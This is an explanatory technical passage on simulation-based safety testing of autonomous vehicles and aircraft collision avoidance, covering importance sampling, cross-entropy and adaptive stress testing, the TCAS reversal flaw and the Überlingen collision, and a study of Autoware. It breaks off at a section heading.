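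Some generated crashes may also be unavoidable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash against the tested system only if a simulated careful driver from UN Regulation 157 would have avoided it in the same encounter. By this standard, the system was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes that the paper's generator produced, about twice the share for the best of three other generators.

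### What a matching crash rate proves

A model tuned to reproduce a crash total will match that total even if its crashes happen for the wrong reasons, so the match does not validate the model's predictions for a different driver.

Suppose two models each produce 10 crashes per million km among human drivers. In the first, nine are rear-end crashes after hard braking and one is caused by a failure to give way. In the second, the numbers are reversed. If an automated car brakes hard three times as often as a human, and rear-end crashes rise in proportion, the first model predicts 28 crashes per million km and the second predicts 12.

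A modeller can address this objection by tuning the model only to the crash total, then checking it against crash types and causes. Yan and colleagues also tuned their model to crash types, so its match on types is not independent evidence. They did not tune it to crash severity or to the distances between vehicles in near misses, and it reproduced both. This is better evidence, although it comes from the same roundabout. They checked only ordinary driving at a second roundabout, in Germany. CrashSim's match on crash types is also weak evidence, because Peng and colleagues supplied the type statistics as an input.

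Checking a model against held-back data also requires enough crashes. If rear-end crashes make up 30% of real crashes and 50% of simulated ones, 10 held-back crashes would include about three rear-end crashes instead of the five the simulation predicts, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 200 held-back crashes, there would be about 60 instead of 100, which chance would almost never produce.

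Comparing simulated and real crashes by cause is a stronger check than comparing them by type, because crashes of the same type can respond differently to a change in driving. If the car ahead brakes earlier and more gently, a driver who has misjudged the gap has time to recover, but a driver who is reading a message may still hit the car. Police reports may not show which happened, but a tester with in-car video could measure the share of drivers in rear-end crashes who were looking away and compare it with the share in the simulation.

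## Sampling rare failures from a stochastic model

Even a stochastic model with accurate tails produces failures only as often as real traffic does. To study those failures or measure how common they are, a tester usually has to make them more frequent in the simulation and then correct for that change.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws runs from the unmodified model and estimates the failure probability, P, as the fraction of runs that fail. N runs contain about NP failures. When failures are rare, the typical error of the estimate is 1/√(NP) of the true value, so 100 failures give an error of about 10%.

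Suppose aggressive cut-ins occur in 1 run in 10,000, 2% of them end in a crash, and nothing else causes crashes. The failure probability is then 2 in a million, so a tester needs 50 million runs to see about 100 crashes. At 10 seconds per run, that would take one machine almost 16 years. For aircraft, Katz and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, which would require billions of simulated encounters.

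### Drawing danger more often

Importance sampling replaces the model's distribution p with a more dangerous distribution q. To see why this can still give the right answer, let F(x) be 1 if run x fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

P_fail = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

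The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failure has weight p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester draws N runs from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N.

In the cut-in example, the tester could make aggressive cut-ins happen in half the runs. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 would contain one and about 100 would crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct crash rate, 2 in a million. The typical error is about 10%, the same as for 50 million plain runs, because both estimates are based on about 100 crashes. Liu and colleagues used traffic reweighted on this principle to measure Autoware's crash rate.

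Reweighting does not correct errors in p, but the tester can correct an error with little work after finding it. Suppose real drivers cut in aggressively three times as often as the modelled ones, so that the true rate is 6 in a million. If the modelled cut-ins are otherwise realistic, the tester can reuse the existing runs and get the right answer by tripling each crash's weight to 0.0006.

### When the weights mislead

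An importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, only if q can produce every failure that p can. Suppose one run in a million also crashes without an aggressive cut-in. The true crash rate is then 3 in a million, but a tester who simulates only aggressive cut-ins will still report 2 in a million.

The half-and-half q meets the condition but does little better in practice. Its 5,000 ordinary runs include a crash in only about one test in 200, and the other 199 tests give an estimate of about 2 in a million. When an ordinary run crashes, its weight is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, which raises that test's estimate to about 202 in a million. The average over all 200 tests is correct, although none of the individual estimates is close to it.

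A tester can recognise the jump by calculating how many equally weighted crashes the sample is worth:

effective number of crashes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size for 100 crashes with a weight of 0.0002 each is 100. Adding one crash with a weight of 2 reduces it to about 1, because that crash determines almost the whole estimate. In the other 199 tests, the effective sample size gives no sign of missing failures, because it is calculated only from failures in the sample.

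Long runs make the weights less stable. As Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, the weight of a run is a product over its time steps:

weight = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose a background driver brakes hard in 1% of time steps under p and 10% under q. Each step with hard braking multiplies the weight by 0.1, and each other step multiplies it by 1.1. A typical run of 100 steps under q has ten steps of hard braking and a weight of about 1 in 2 million. A run with only one such step has a weight of about 1,250. Runs of this kind make up 37% of those drawn from p but only 1 in 3,400 of those drawn from q. If most real crashes follow a single badly timed brake, only about three in 10,000 runs drawn from q will be of the relevant kind, each with a weight of about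 1,250.

According to Delecki and colleagues, the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities in a run. A tester can limit this growth by changing the probabilities only at the steps where the change matters. If q makes hard braking more common only during the five steps when the tested car is close behind, the other 95 steps multiply the weight by 1, so no run's weight can exceed 1.1⁵, or about 1.6.

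### The cross-entropy method

The ideal q would draw only failing runs, in proportion to their probability under p. Every run would then have a weight equal to P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing P_fail, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in stages:

1. Draw runs from the current q, which starts out equal to p, and score how dangerous each one was, for example by its shortest time to collision.
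2. Keep the most dangerous runs, such as the worst tenth.
3. Adjust q to make the kept runs as probable as possible, counting each in proportion to its weight.
4. Repeat until the kept runs are failures. Then draw a fresh sample from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate.

The name comes from cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, which the third step minimises.

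For example, suppose the closing speed in a cut-in follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and the tested car crashes whenever the closing speed exceeds 12 m/s. The table shows what the method would do with many draws if it changed the mean but not the standard deviation.

| Round | Mean closing speed under q | Share of runs that crash | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
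| 1 | 4.0 m/s | 1 in 32,000 | Above 6.6 m/s |
| 2 | 7.5 m/s | 1.2% | Above 10.1 m/s |
| 3 | 10.6 m/s | 25% | Above 12 m/s |
| Final sample | 12.5 m/s | 59% | |

The first round probably contains no crashes, but its fastest cut-ins still show which way to shift q. The method therefore needs a score that worsens gradually before a failure. It also needs a q flexible enough to cover every kind of failure. If the car also crashed at very low closing speeds, a single bell curve centered at 12.5 m/s would almost never produce those crashes.

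### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind worked on the harder case in which the tester sees only whether a run failed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), they trained a neural network to predict failure from a run's starting conditions. One of their test systems, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken about 300,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken more episodes than training the humanoid.

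The predictor learned from falls earlier in the humanoid's training, when the humanoid was weaker and fell more often. It learned which starting positions were difficult and how the risk changed as training progressed. To find a failure, the software drew many starting positions from the distribution p and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk. A second system drove a lone car on randomly generated racetracks and failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three.

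| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the driver's failure probability | 11,000 | 750 |

Across five trained versions of each system, the median saving in finding a failure was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. The savings in estimation were much smaller, at 34-fold and 14-fold. Estimation requires failures of every important kind in the right proportions, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

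To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues multiplied the probability of sampling each starting position by the square root of its predicted risk. The multiplier for a position with a 100% risk was therefore ten times that for a position with a 1% risk, whereas multiplying by the risk itself would have made it a hundred times as large. The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the predictions are right, because a run's outcome also depends on chance events after the start.

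The approach assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. If training removes every old weakness and introduces a new one, the predictor will direct testing to the wrong cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps little with failures too rare for plain sampling to find.

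### A test in highway traffic

Also in 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a car in traffic. They simulated five background vehicles on about 2 km of a Californian motorway, using neural networks trained on recordings from that road. The method could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters that controlled how they drove. They limited these changes to keep the driving realistic and the weights stable.

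The final q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. It had learned to box in the tested car and make the vehicles behind it start 20% faster. Many of the events were sideswipes, partly because the team measured danger by the time to collision from the centre of the tested car, and a car's sides are closer to its centre than its front or rear.

For a driving system that relied mainly on lidar, the rarest event in the comparison was a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less. The estimates below are in events per million runs.

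| Method | Runs in the estimate | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The cross-entropy estimate was more precise at equal sample sizes, but that comparison leaves out the search for q, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The search was worthwhile for the second system, which drove using camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had found with the lidar system, so the search needed only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 runs in each estimate, the standard error for the rarest event in that comparison was 46 per million with plain sampling and 18 per million with cross-entropy.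 Adding the search's 20,000 runs to the plain sample would have reduced its standard error only to about 39 per million.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A tester who wants to know what to fix first may care more about the likeliest failure than about the total probability. Adaptive stress testing searches for it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) let the software control the random events around the system under test. The reward has three parts:

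- **At each time step**, the software receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, so improbable events cost more.
- **If the run ends in failure**, it receives a bonus.
- **If the run ends safely**, it pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft or cars missed each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, add a penalty of 13.8 points, while one event with a probability of 1 in 10 million adds 16.1. If both cases lead to a crash, the software therefore ranks the three moderately unusual events higher, whose combined probability is 1 in a million.

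Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. An encounter model supplied the starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' movements. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain sampling found none in the same computing time.

The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the software then chose the pilots' movements, so the 18% is not a failure probability. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. A variant of the method compares two systems by looking for encounters in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found failures of ACAS X alone in 10 and of TCAS alone in 22, which fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer.

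### More reliable estimates

To handle long runs, Delecki and colleagues used a neural network that chooses q at each time step from the current state. Their software keeps a collection of runs, tends to replace them with ones closer to failure or more probable under p, and then trains the network on the collection. They compared this method with plain sampling and a version of the cross-entropy method on four simulated systems, allowing 50,000 runs for each estimate. The last three columns show the average size of the error over ten trials.

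| System | Steps per run | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls to only one side. Its estimates were a little under half the true value and hardly varied between trials, so a tester who repeated the test would have found nearly the same wrong answer each time and might have trusted it. Plain sampling had a larger average error, but its estimates varied so much that the problem would have been obvious.

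The new method's 6% error on the pendulum is about as small as this experiment could measure. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true failure probability from 10 million plain runs, which contained only about 200 failures, so their estimate is uncertain by about 7%. The systems tested are also simple. The car, for example, follows the Intelligent Driver Model.

Other methods avoid large weights by splitting a rare failure into a series of more common stages. If 1 run in 10 comes within 3 seconds of a collision, 1 in 10 of those comes within 2 seconds, and four further stages have the same probability, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. The software starts each stage from runs that passed the previous one and changes them slightly at random, so a few thousand runs per stage may be enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with industry practitioners,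 reports that the practitioners already use such techniques. Their main concern was scenarios with many parameters, where a run can be changed in many different ways.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sharp cut-offs between stages with gradual ones and used information about which changes would make a run more dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, by Lipkis and Agogino at NASA, used adaptive stress testing to find a likely failure, then changed it at random to generate others. Starting from a known failure saves the time needed to reach a first one, but small changes may never lead from one kind of failure to a very different one.

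A tester may also want to know how far an estimate from a finite sample can be from the true value. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, propose an importance sampling estimator with an error bound at a stated confidence level. Such a bound covers sampling error, but not errors in the model itself.

### Finding failures in a commercial truck

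Most of this work used simple driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tested the planning software in a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, a car cut in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000.

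The team then tried adaptive stress testing and a method based on a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data. Like the cross-entropy method, the diffusion method repeatedly retrains on the most dangerous runs, here the worst 30%. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, compared with about 3% for the diffusion method.

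The difference in numbers understates how useful the diffusion method's nine collisions were. Adaptive stress testing had settled on one pattern of position errors. Although its reward favours likely failures, that pattern was vastly less probable under the model than the errors the diffusion method found. The diffusion method's collisions were also more varied. Warner and colleagues attributed five of them to the planner and classed the other four as unavoidable, because avoiding them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage.

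They did not estimate a failure probability for the truck on real roads, and could not have done so from this test. They based the size of the position errors on a safety requirement, not on measurements of the truck's sensors. They argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That does not necessarily follow, because the model draws a new error at each time step. A real sensor with smaller errors could be more dangerous if it placed the car too far to one side for several seconds.

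### What faster sampling cannot reach

An inaccurate p matters less when searching for failures than when estimating their probability. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method can still find dangerous situations when p is inaccurate. An engineer can fix a real weakness without knowing exactly how often it matters. But the search may also find failures that are less likely than they appear. In some of the ACAS X failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model implied, because it left out the early traffic alerts that would have warned the pilot.

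Neither reweighting nor searching can produce an event that is impossible in the model. Sinha and colleagues state that their method assumes every failure lies within the modelled domain by definition, and they suggest monitoring the deployed system for conditions the model does not cover. In the truck test, the only random disturbance was an error in the position of the nearest vehicle. More runs could reveal other harmful patterns of position error, but none would show what the truck does when its sensors miss the vehicle altogether.

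## Flaws that simulation missed in aircraft collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance system TCAS has been in service since the early 1990s. Engineers tested successive versions both in a hand-designed environment and with fitted encounter models, so its history shows which flaws each kind of test found in time. One serious flaw entered service even though the tests had probably produced examples of it.

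### How TCAS gives and reverses an instruction

TCAS estimates how soon each nearby aircraft will reach its closest point. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. As Katz and colleagues explain, TCAS assumes that the other aircraft will keep its current course and speed, and that its own pilot will start to respond after five seconds. It then calculates the vertical separation that a climb and a descent would each produce, and picks the direction that gives more.

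If both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. If both units choose the same direction, the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority and the other must change. A reversal is a later switch between climb and descend, made when the first instruction is no longer working. If both aircraft have TCAS, both instructions must switch.

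### Two aircraft that meant to level off

An incident in Seattle exposed a flaw in TCAS soon after version 6.04 of its software came out in late 1992. Drumm (1996) recounts in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* that one aircraft was climbing and the other descending, and both meant to level off 1,000 feet apart. TCAS had no information about these plans, so each unit assumed the other aircraft would keep climbing or descending and instructed its own pilot to cross the other's altitude. One pilot apparently levelled off as the controller had instructed, while the other followed TCAS.

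Suppose that, 25 seconds before their closest approach, one aircraft is at 9,700 feet and climbing to 10,000, while the other is at 11,300 feet and descending to 11,000. Both are moving vertically at 3,000 feet per minute. TCAS calculates that telling the lower aircraft to descend would leave about 250 feet between them, while letting them cross altitudes would leave 900. The table shows the heights at closest approach, ignoring the time it takes to level off.

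| What the pilots do | First aircraft | Second aircraft | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level off as planned | 10,000 ft | 11,000 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Both obey TCAS and cross | 10,950 ft | 10,050 ft | 900 ft |
| The first levels off, the second obeys TCAS | 10,000 ft | 10,050 ft | 50 ft |

The aircraft in Seattle were far enough apart horizontally to avoid a near mid-air collision. In some simulated variations of the incident, however, the aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically even though both pilots followed the crossing instruction. Engineers had generally thought that the instruction was undesirable but would have been safe if both pilots had followed it. TCAS was slow to detect that an aircraft was levelling off, and an error in its logic could cause it to show the pilot the wrong vertical speed to maintain. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to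 install a corrected version, 6.04a, by the end of 1994.

### A test generator set by hand

Drumm evaluated the correction with about two million encounters from the FAA's Fast-Time Encounter Generator. The research organisation MITRE, which developed the TCAS decision logic, had sorted recordings from before TCAS into ten shapes of encounter, which became twenty classes when each was split by whether the aircraft crossed in altitude.

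Engineers then chose the parameter values. Vertical speeds, for example, generally ranged from a descent of 5,000 feet per minute to a climb of 5,000, in steps of 2,000. They timed manoeuvres to give TCAS the most trouble and assumed that the aircraft would pass with no horizontal gap. The generator was therefore a hand-designed environment, although its classes came from recordings. TCAS's failure rates in these simulations did not estimate its failure rates in real traffic.

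The engineers called a near mid-air collision unresolved if it would have happened even without TCAS, and induced if TCAS had caused it. International guidelines set a goal of resolving 90 of every 100 existing near mid-air collisions while inducing no more than two.

Version 6.04a resolved every Seattle-type encounter in the simulation. When one pilot ignored TCAS, however, up to 35% of encounters in some classes ended in unresolved failures and up to 10% in induced ones. Drumm's team judged that studying these encounters in depth would be unproductive, because the pilot's failure to respond seemed to outweigh every other cause. But the TCAS software also affects how well the pilot who does obey is protected.

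### What the tests of version 7 caught

Until version 7, TCAS could reverse an instruction only when the other aircraft did not have TCAS. The designers had assumed that pilots with TCAS would always obey it. Experience showed that they did not always do so, so version 7 also allowed reversals when both aircraft had TCAS. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) tested the new logic with the same generator, again using about two million encounters.

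The tests found serious faults before release. In an early version, some pairs of aircraft kept reversing until they ran out of time and had a near mid-air collision. The designers limited each encounter to one reversal, but even a single reversal often did harm. In one of the most common classes of encounter, all 87 with a reversal lost vertical separation, and 68 of them ended in near mid-air collisions. After another redesign, TCAS reversed in 856 encounters of that class; 41 of these lost separation and six ended in near mid-air collisions.

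When both pilots obeyed, 407 failures remained, and Chludzinski sorted them into 17 groups. In one group, an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended 20 seconds before closest approach, towards another that was flying nearly level. The evaluation classed every group as either unlikely to occur or impossible to fix. Calling a group unlikely relied on expert judgement, because the generator did not reproduce how often such encounters happen.

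Certification tests of complete TCAS units then revealed three more problems. These tests included the transponder and deliberate surveillance errors, so they exercised parts of the software that the simulations did not. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) reports that the engineers checked the corrected software only at a high level and did not repeat the in-depth analysis.

### The reversal that came too late

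Version 7 of TCAS could still reverse an advisory too late or not at all, a flaw engineers called SA01. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain the problem in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*. Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, and TCAS tells the first to climb and the second to descend. But a controller has just told the first to descend, and its pilot follows the controller, so both aircraft descend. A reversal would tell the first pilot to keep descending and the second to climb.

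Two rules could prevent TCAS from reversing its instructions. Under the first, only the aircraft with priority could start a reversal. If that was the first aircraft, its TCAS might not start one, because its calculations were based on its own pilot obeying and could keep showing that a climb would solve the problem. The second rule blocked reversals when the aircraft had almost no vertical separation, which is common when they descend together. This rule could also cause trouble when the other aircraft had no TCAS.

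The in-depth tests used the standard simulated pilot, which waits five seconds and then accelerates firmly in the right direction. In recordings from the Boston area, most pilots did not respond both promptly and correctly, and a relatively high share moved the wrong way.

The generator could produce the dangerous behaviour. When a simulated pilot ignored TCAS, the aircraft followed its original path, which could lead in the opposite direction to the instruction. Chludzinski's 1999 evaluation produced only summary counts for these runs, and the counts looked encouraging. In one class, induced failures fell from 6.3% of encounters with version 6.04a to 0.8% with version 7. Chludzinski explained in a 2009 report that the team had enough time and money to study encounters between two TCAS aircraft in depth only when both pilots obeyed. The earlier runs therefore probably contained SA01 failures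 that nobody examined individually.

Averaging results from a stochastic model could hide the flaw. MITRE's safety study had found version 7 satisfactory overall. Such studies often report a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Zeitlin and colleagues point out that this number doesn't show how many of the remaining failures involved reversals.

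### From a prediction to a collision

Simulation did eventually reveal SA01. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports that European modellers discovered it in early 2000, before monitoring detected it in real traffic. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues knew of 12 incidents: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Monitoring programmes had found most of them.

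On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Espindle and colleagues report that SA01 is believed to have been a factor, and Zeitlin and colleagues say that a reversal might have avoided the collision. The reversal would have had to come early enough for the Boeing's crew to stop descending and climb.

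The modellers had published their warning more than two years before the collision. It came too late to change version 7, and the American committee responsible for TCAS standards disbanded in 2001, leaving no clear way to deal with the problem. The committee was meeting again by April 2004, and the final design of the reversal correction dates from February 2007.

To estimate the risk, Zeitlin and colleagues began with one European airline, which had two SA01 events between TCAS-equipped aircraft in 14 months. At 30,190 flight hours a month, this gives about 4.7 events per million flight hours. They estimated that 0.46% of such events would end in a collision:

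4.7 per million × 0.0046 ≈ 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours

At the estimated rate, Europe's 12.5 million or so flight hours a year would produce about one collision every four years, which exceeded the international safety target. The estimate is based on only two events, so the 95% range for the event rate is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million flight hours. If 0.46% of these events end in a collision, that range corresponds to anywhere from one collision every 30 years to about one a year.

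The central estimate also implies about 59 events a year in Europe, where investigators knew of only eight since the end of 2000. Either they missed most events or the airline's experience was unusual. Monitoring covered only part of the traffic, so the small number of known events doesn't rule out the higher rate.

### Testing the correction with extreme encounters

Version 7.1 of TCAS began checking whether the aircraft's vertical movement matches the instruction. If it doesn't, TCAS uses the actual movement in its calculations. Version 7.1 also relaxed the rule that blocked TCAS from reversing an instruction when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude.

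Chludzinski's 2009 evaluation used about 8.4 million encounters from the hand-set generator. It compared versions 7 and 7.1 of TCAS in detail, including in encounters where one pilot ignored the system.

| Type of encounter | Failures that version 7.1 removed | New failures in version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots obey TCAS | 0 | 23 |
| One pilot ignores TCAS | 648 | 40 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |

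These results support the explanation that the 1999 team had failures in its data but did not examine them. The same generator, with additional altitudes, produced hundreds of encounters in which version 7 failed and the new logic succeeded.

The correction also caused new failures in the tests. In most of the 23 with obedient pilots, TCAS instructed an aircraft moving vertically at 5,000 feet per minute to change direction. Because the aircraft needed time to do so and TCAS was slow to register the change, the two aircraft appeared to be moving in the same direction, which triggered an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski considered these failures undesirable but not alarming, because they involved extreme vertical speeds and an uncommon set of equipment.

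An earlier draft of the correction did more harm, because tests with the generator showed that one part of it made TCAS perform worse when both pilots obeyed its instructions. That part was meant to prevent bad reversals that had appeared only in simulations. The designers withdrew it so that it would not delay the fix for events seen in real traffic.

### Testing it with modelled traffic

Espindle and colleagues estimated how much safer version 7.1 would make real flying by using importance sampling to draw 500,000 encounters from the American model of paired aircraft described earlier. The risk ratio fell from 1.61% to 1.59% if both pilots obeyed TCAS, and from 9.85% to 9.61% if one ignored it.

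Earlier studies had tested the reversal correction alone with other encounter models. The table gives the risk ratios when one pilot obeys and the other does not. The last row covers all of version 7.1. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) model blends American and European data.

| Encounter model | Team running the simulation | Version 7 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
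| Earlier American model | MITRE | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European model | Lincoln Laboratory | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| European model | European team | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| ICAO model | Lincoln Laboratory | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| ICAO model | European team | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 2008 American model | Lincoln Laboratory | 9.85% | 9.61% |

Every study found an improvement, but the risk ratios differ widely. Some of the variation comes from real differences in traffic. Espindle and colleagues found that 60% to 75% of aircraft in the new American model were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and TCAS has more difficulty with aircraft that are climbing or descending. Traffic cannot explain why two teams using the ICAO model got 42.2% and 11.0% for the same version, and Zeitlin and colleagues do not explain the gap. The studies' agreement that there was an improvement is therefore more convincing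 than any single percentage.

The improvement in the 2008 model looks small because it is averaged over many encounters that the correction does not affect. Another encounter model concentrated on SA01 events between two TCAS aircraft. Zeitlin and colleagues report that in Lincoln Laboratory's tests with this model, the correction reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 46%. The reduction was only about 24% in the lowest altitude band, where TCAS gives instructions 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and has little time to detect that a pilot is not following them.

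The studies disagreed on whether the correction would help if every pilot obeyed. Using the European model, Zeitlin and colleagues found that it would slightly increase risk if pilots followed more than about 99% of instructions. This fits the 23 new failures from the generator. Espindle and colleagues found version 7.1 safer however often pilots obeyed, and attributed the small benefit with fully obedient pilots mainly to a separate change to the instructions.

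### Pilots who misunderstood the instruction

That separate change responded to pilot behaviour that the simulations did not include. Version 7 could announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. European monitoring found that some pilots did the opposite and moved closer to the other aircraft. Version 7.1 instead announces "Level off, level off" and requires level flight.

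In both the hand-set generator and Espindle and colleagues' encounter-model tests, pilots either followed an instruction perfectly or ignored it. The two studies could therefore check whether levelling off worked better than a gentler adjustment. In the generator, switching to levelling off prevented 60 failures and caused 17. Neither study could measure the main intended benefit of the switch, that fewer pilots would misunderstand TCAS. To include that benefit, a model would need the probability that a pilot reacts the wrong way to each wording, which engineers could get from recorded responses or from pilots in flight simulators.

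### Replacing the rules

TCAS is hard to correct because its many rules interact. Katz and colleagues write that changing one rule or threshold can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. Partly for this reason, the developers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, derived its instructions from a probabilistic model. The calculation balances the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts and other operational concerns. ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

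The designers still have to assume how pilots will respond. If their model has pilots ignore instructions too rarely, the calculation will give too little weight to protecting a pilot from another who does, and a test based on the same model will not reveal the error. Engineers can check for this by comparing the assumed responses with recordings from aircraft in service, as they did for TCAS around Boston, and by separately studying the runs in which pilots disobey.

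## One driving system tested with both kinds of environment

Several teams tested TCAS in both kinds of environment over decades, so its history doesn't allow a direct comparison. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported results from using both to test the same driving software, Autoware.Universe. They chose Autoware because it is open-source and widely used in research, and they note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Autoware's operating domain in the study was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather.

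In both halves of the study, the testers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so the results measure its planning but not its perception.

### Grading a cut-in by the braking it needs

For the hand-designed half, the team picked 14 scenarios from an existing library. These scenarios match types of crash (head-on, angle, rear-end, sideswipe and pedestrian) that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. The percentage groups crashes by how the vehicles collided, not why, so a rear-end crash on ice would count towards it even though none of the scenarios includes ice.

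To build the cut-in scenario, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of traffic recordings. About one driver in ten had braked harder than 1.96 m/s² after a cut-in, and one in a hundred harder than 4.41 m/s². The team used these values as boundaries between difficulty levels and set the upper limit at 7.06 m/s², roughly the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. The table shows these levels for a car that cuts in while travelling 4 m/s slower than Autoware, assuming that Autoware brakes at once.

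| Gap | Braking needed | Range for the level | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.2 m/s² | Below 0.27 m/s² | Trivial, not run |
| 10 m | 0.8 m/s² | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Low |
| 3 m | 2.7 m/s² | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Medium |
| 1.5 m | 5.3 m/s² | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | High |
| 1 m | 8.0 m/s² | Above 7.06 m/s² | Infeasible, not run |

The 14 scenarios together had 783 cases. The team chose 36 cut-in cases from the middle three levels and ran each three times. As in other hand-designed tests, the share of runs that end in a crash is not a failure probability.

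The grades depend on Autoware arriving at the expected speed. The testers could not control its speed, so they calculated the difficulty for 8.3 m/s, the speed it chose on an empty road. They also calculated the braking Autoware needed in 106 of the 108 cut-in runs. Only two of these runs needed more than 2 m/s², although at least 70 came from cases graded medium or high. Autoware had no collisions in this scenario, but it mostly faced gentler cut-ins than the grades suggest.

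### Six passes and eight failures

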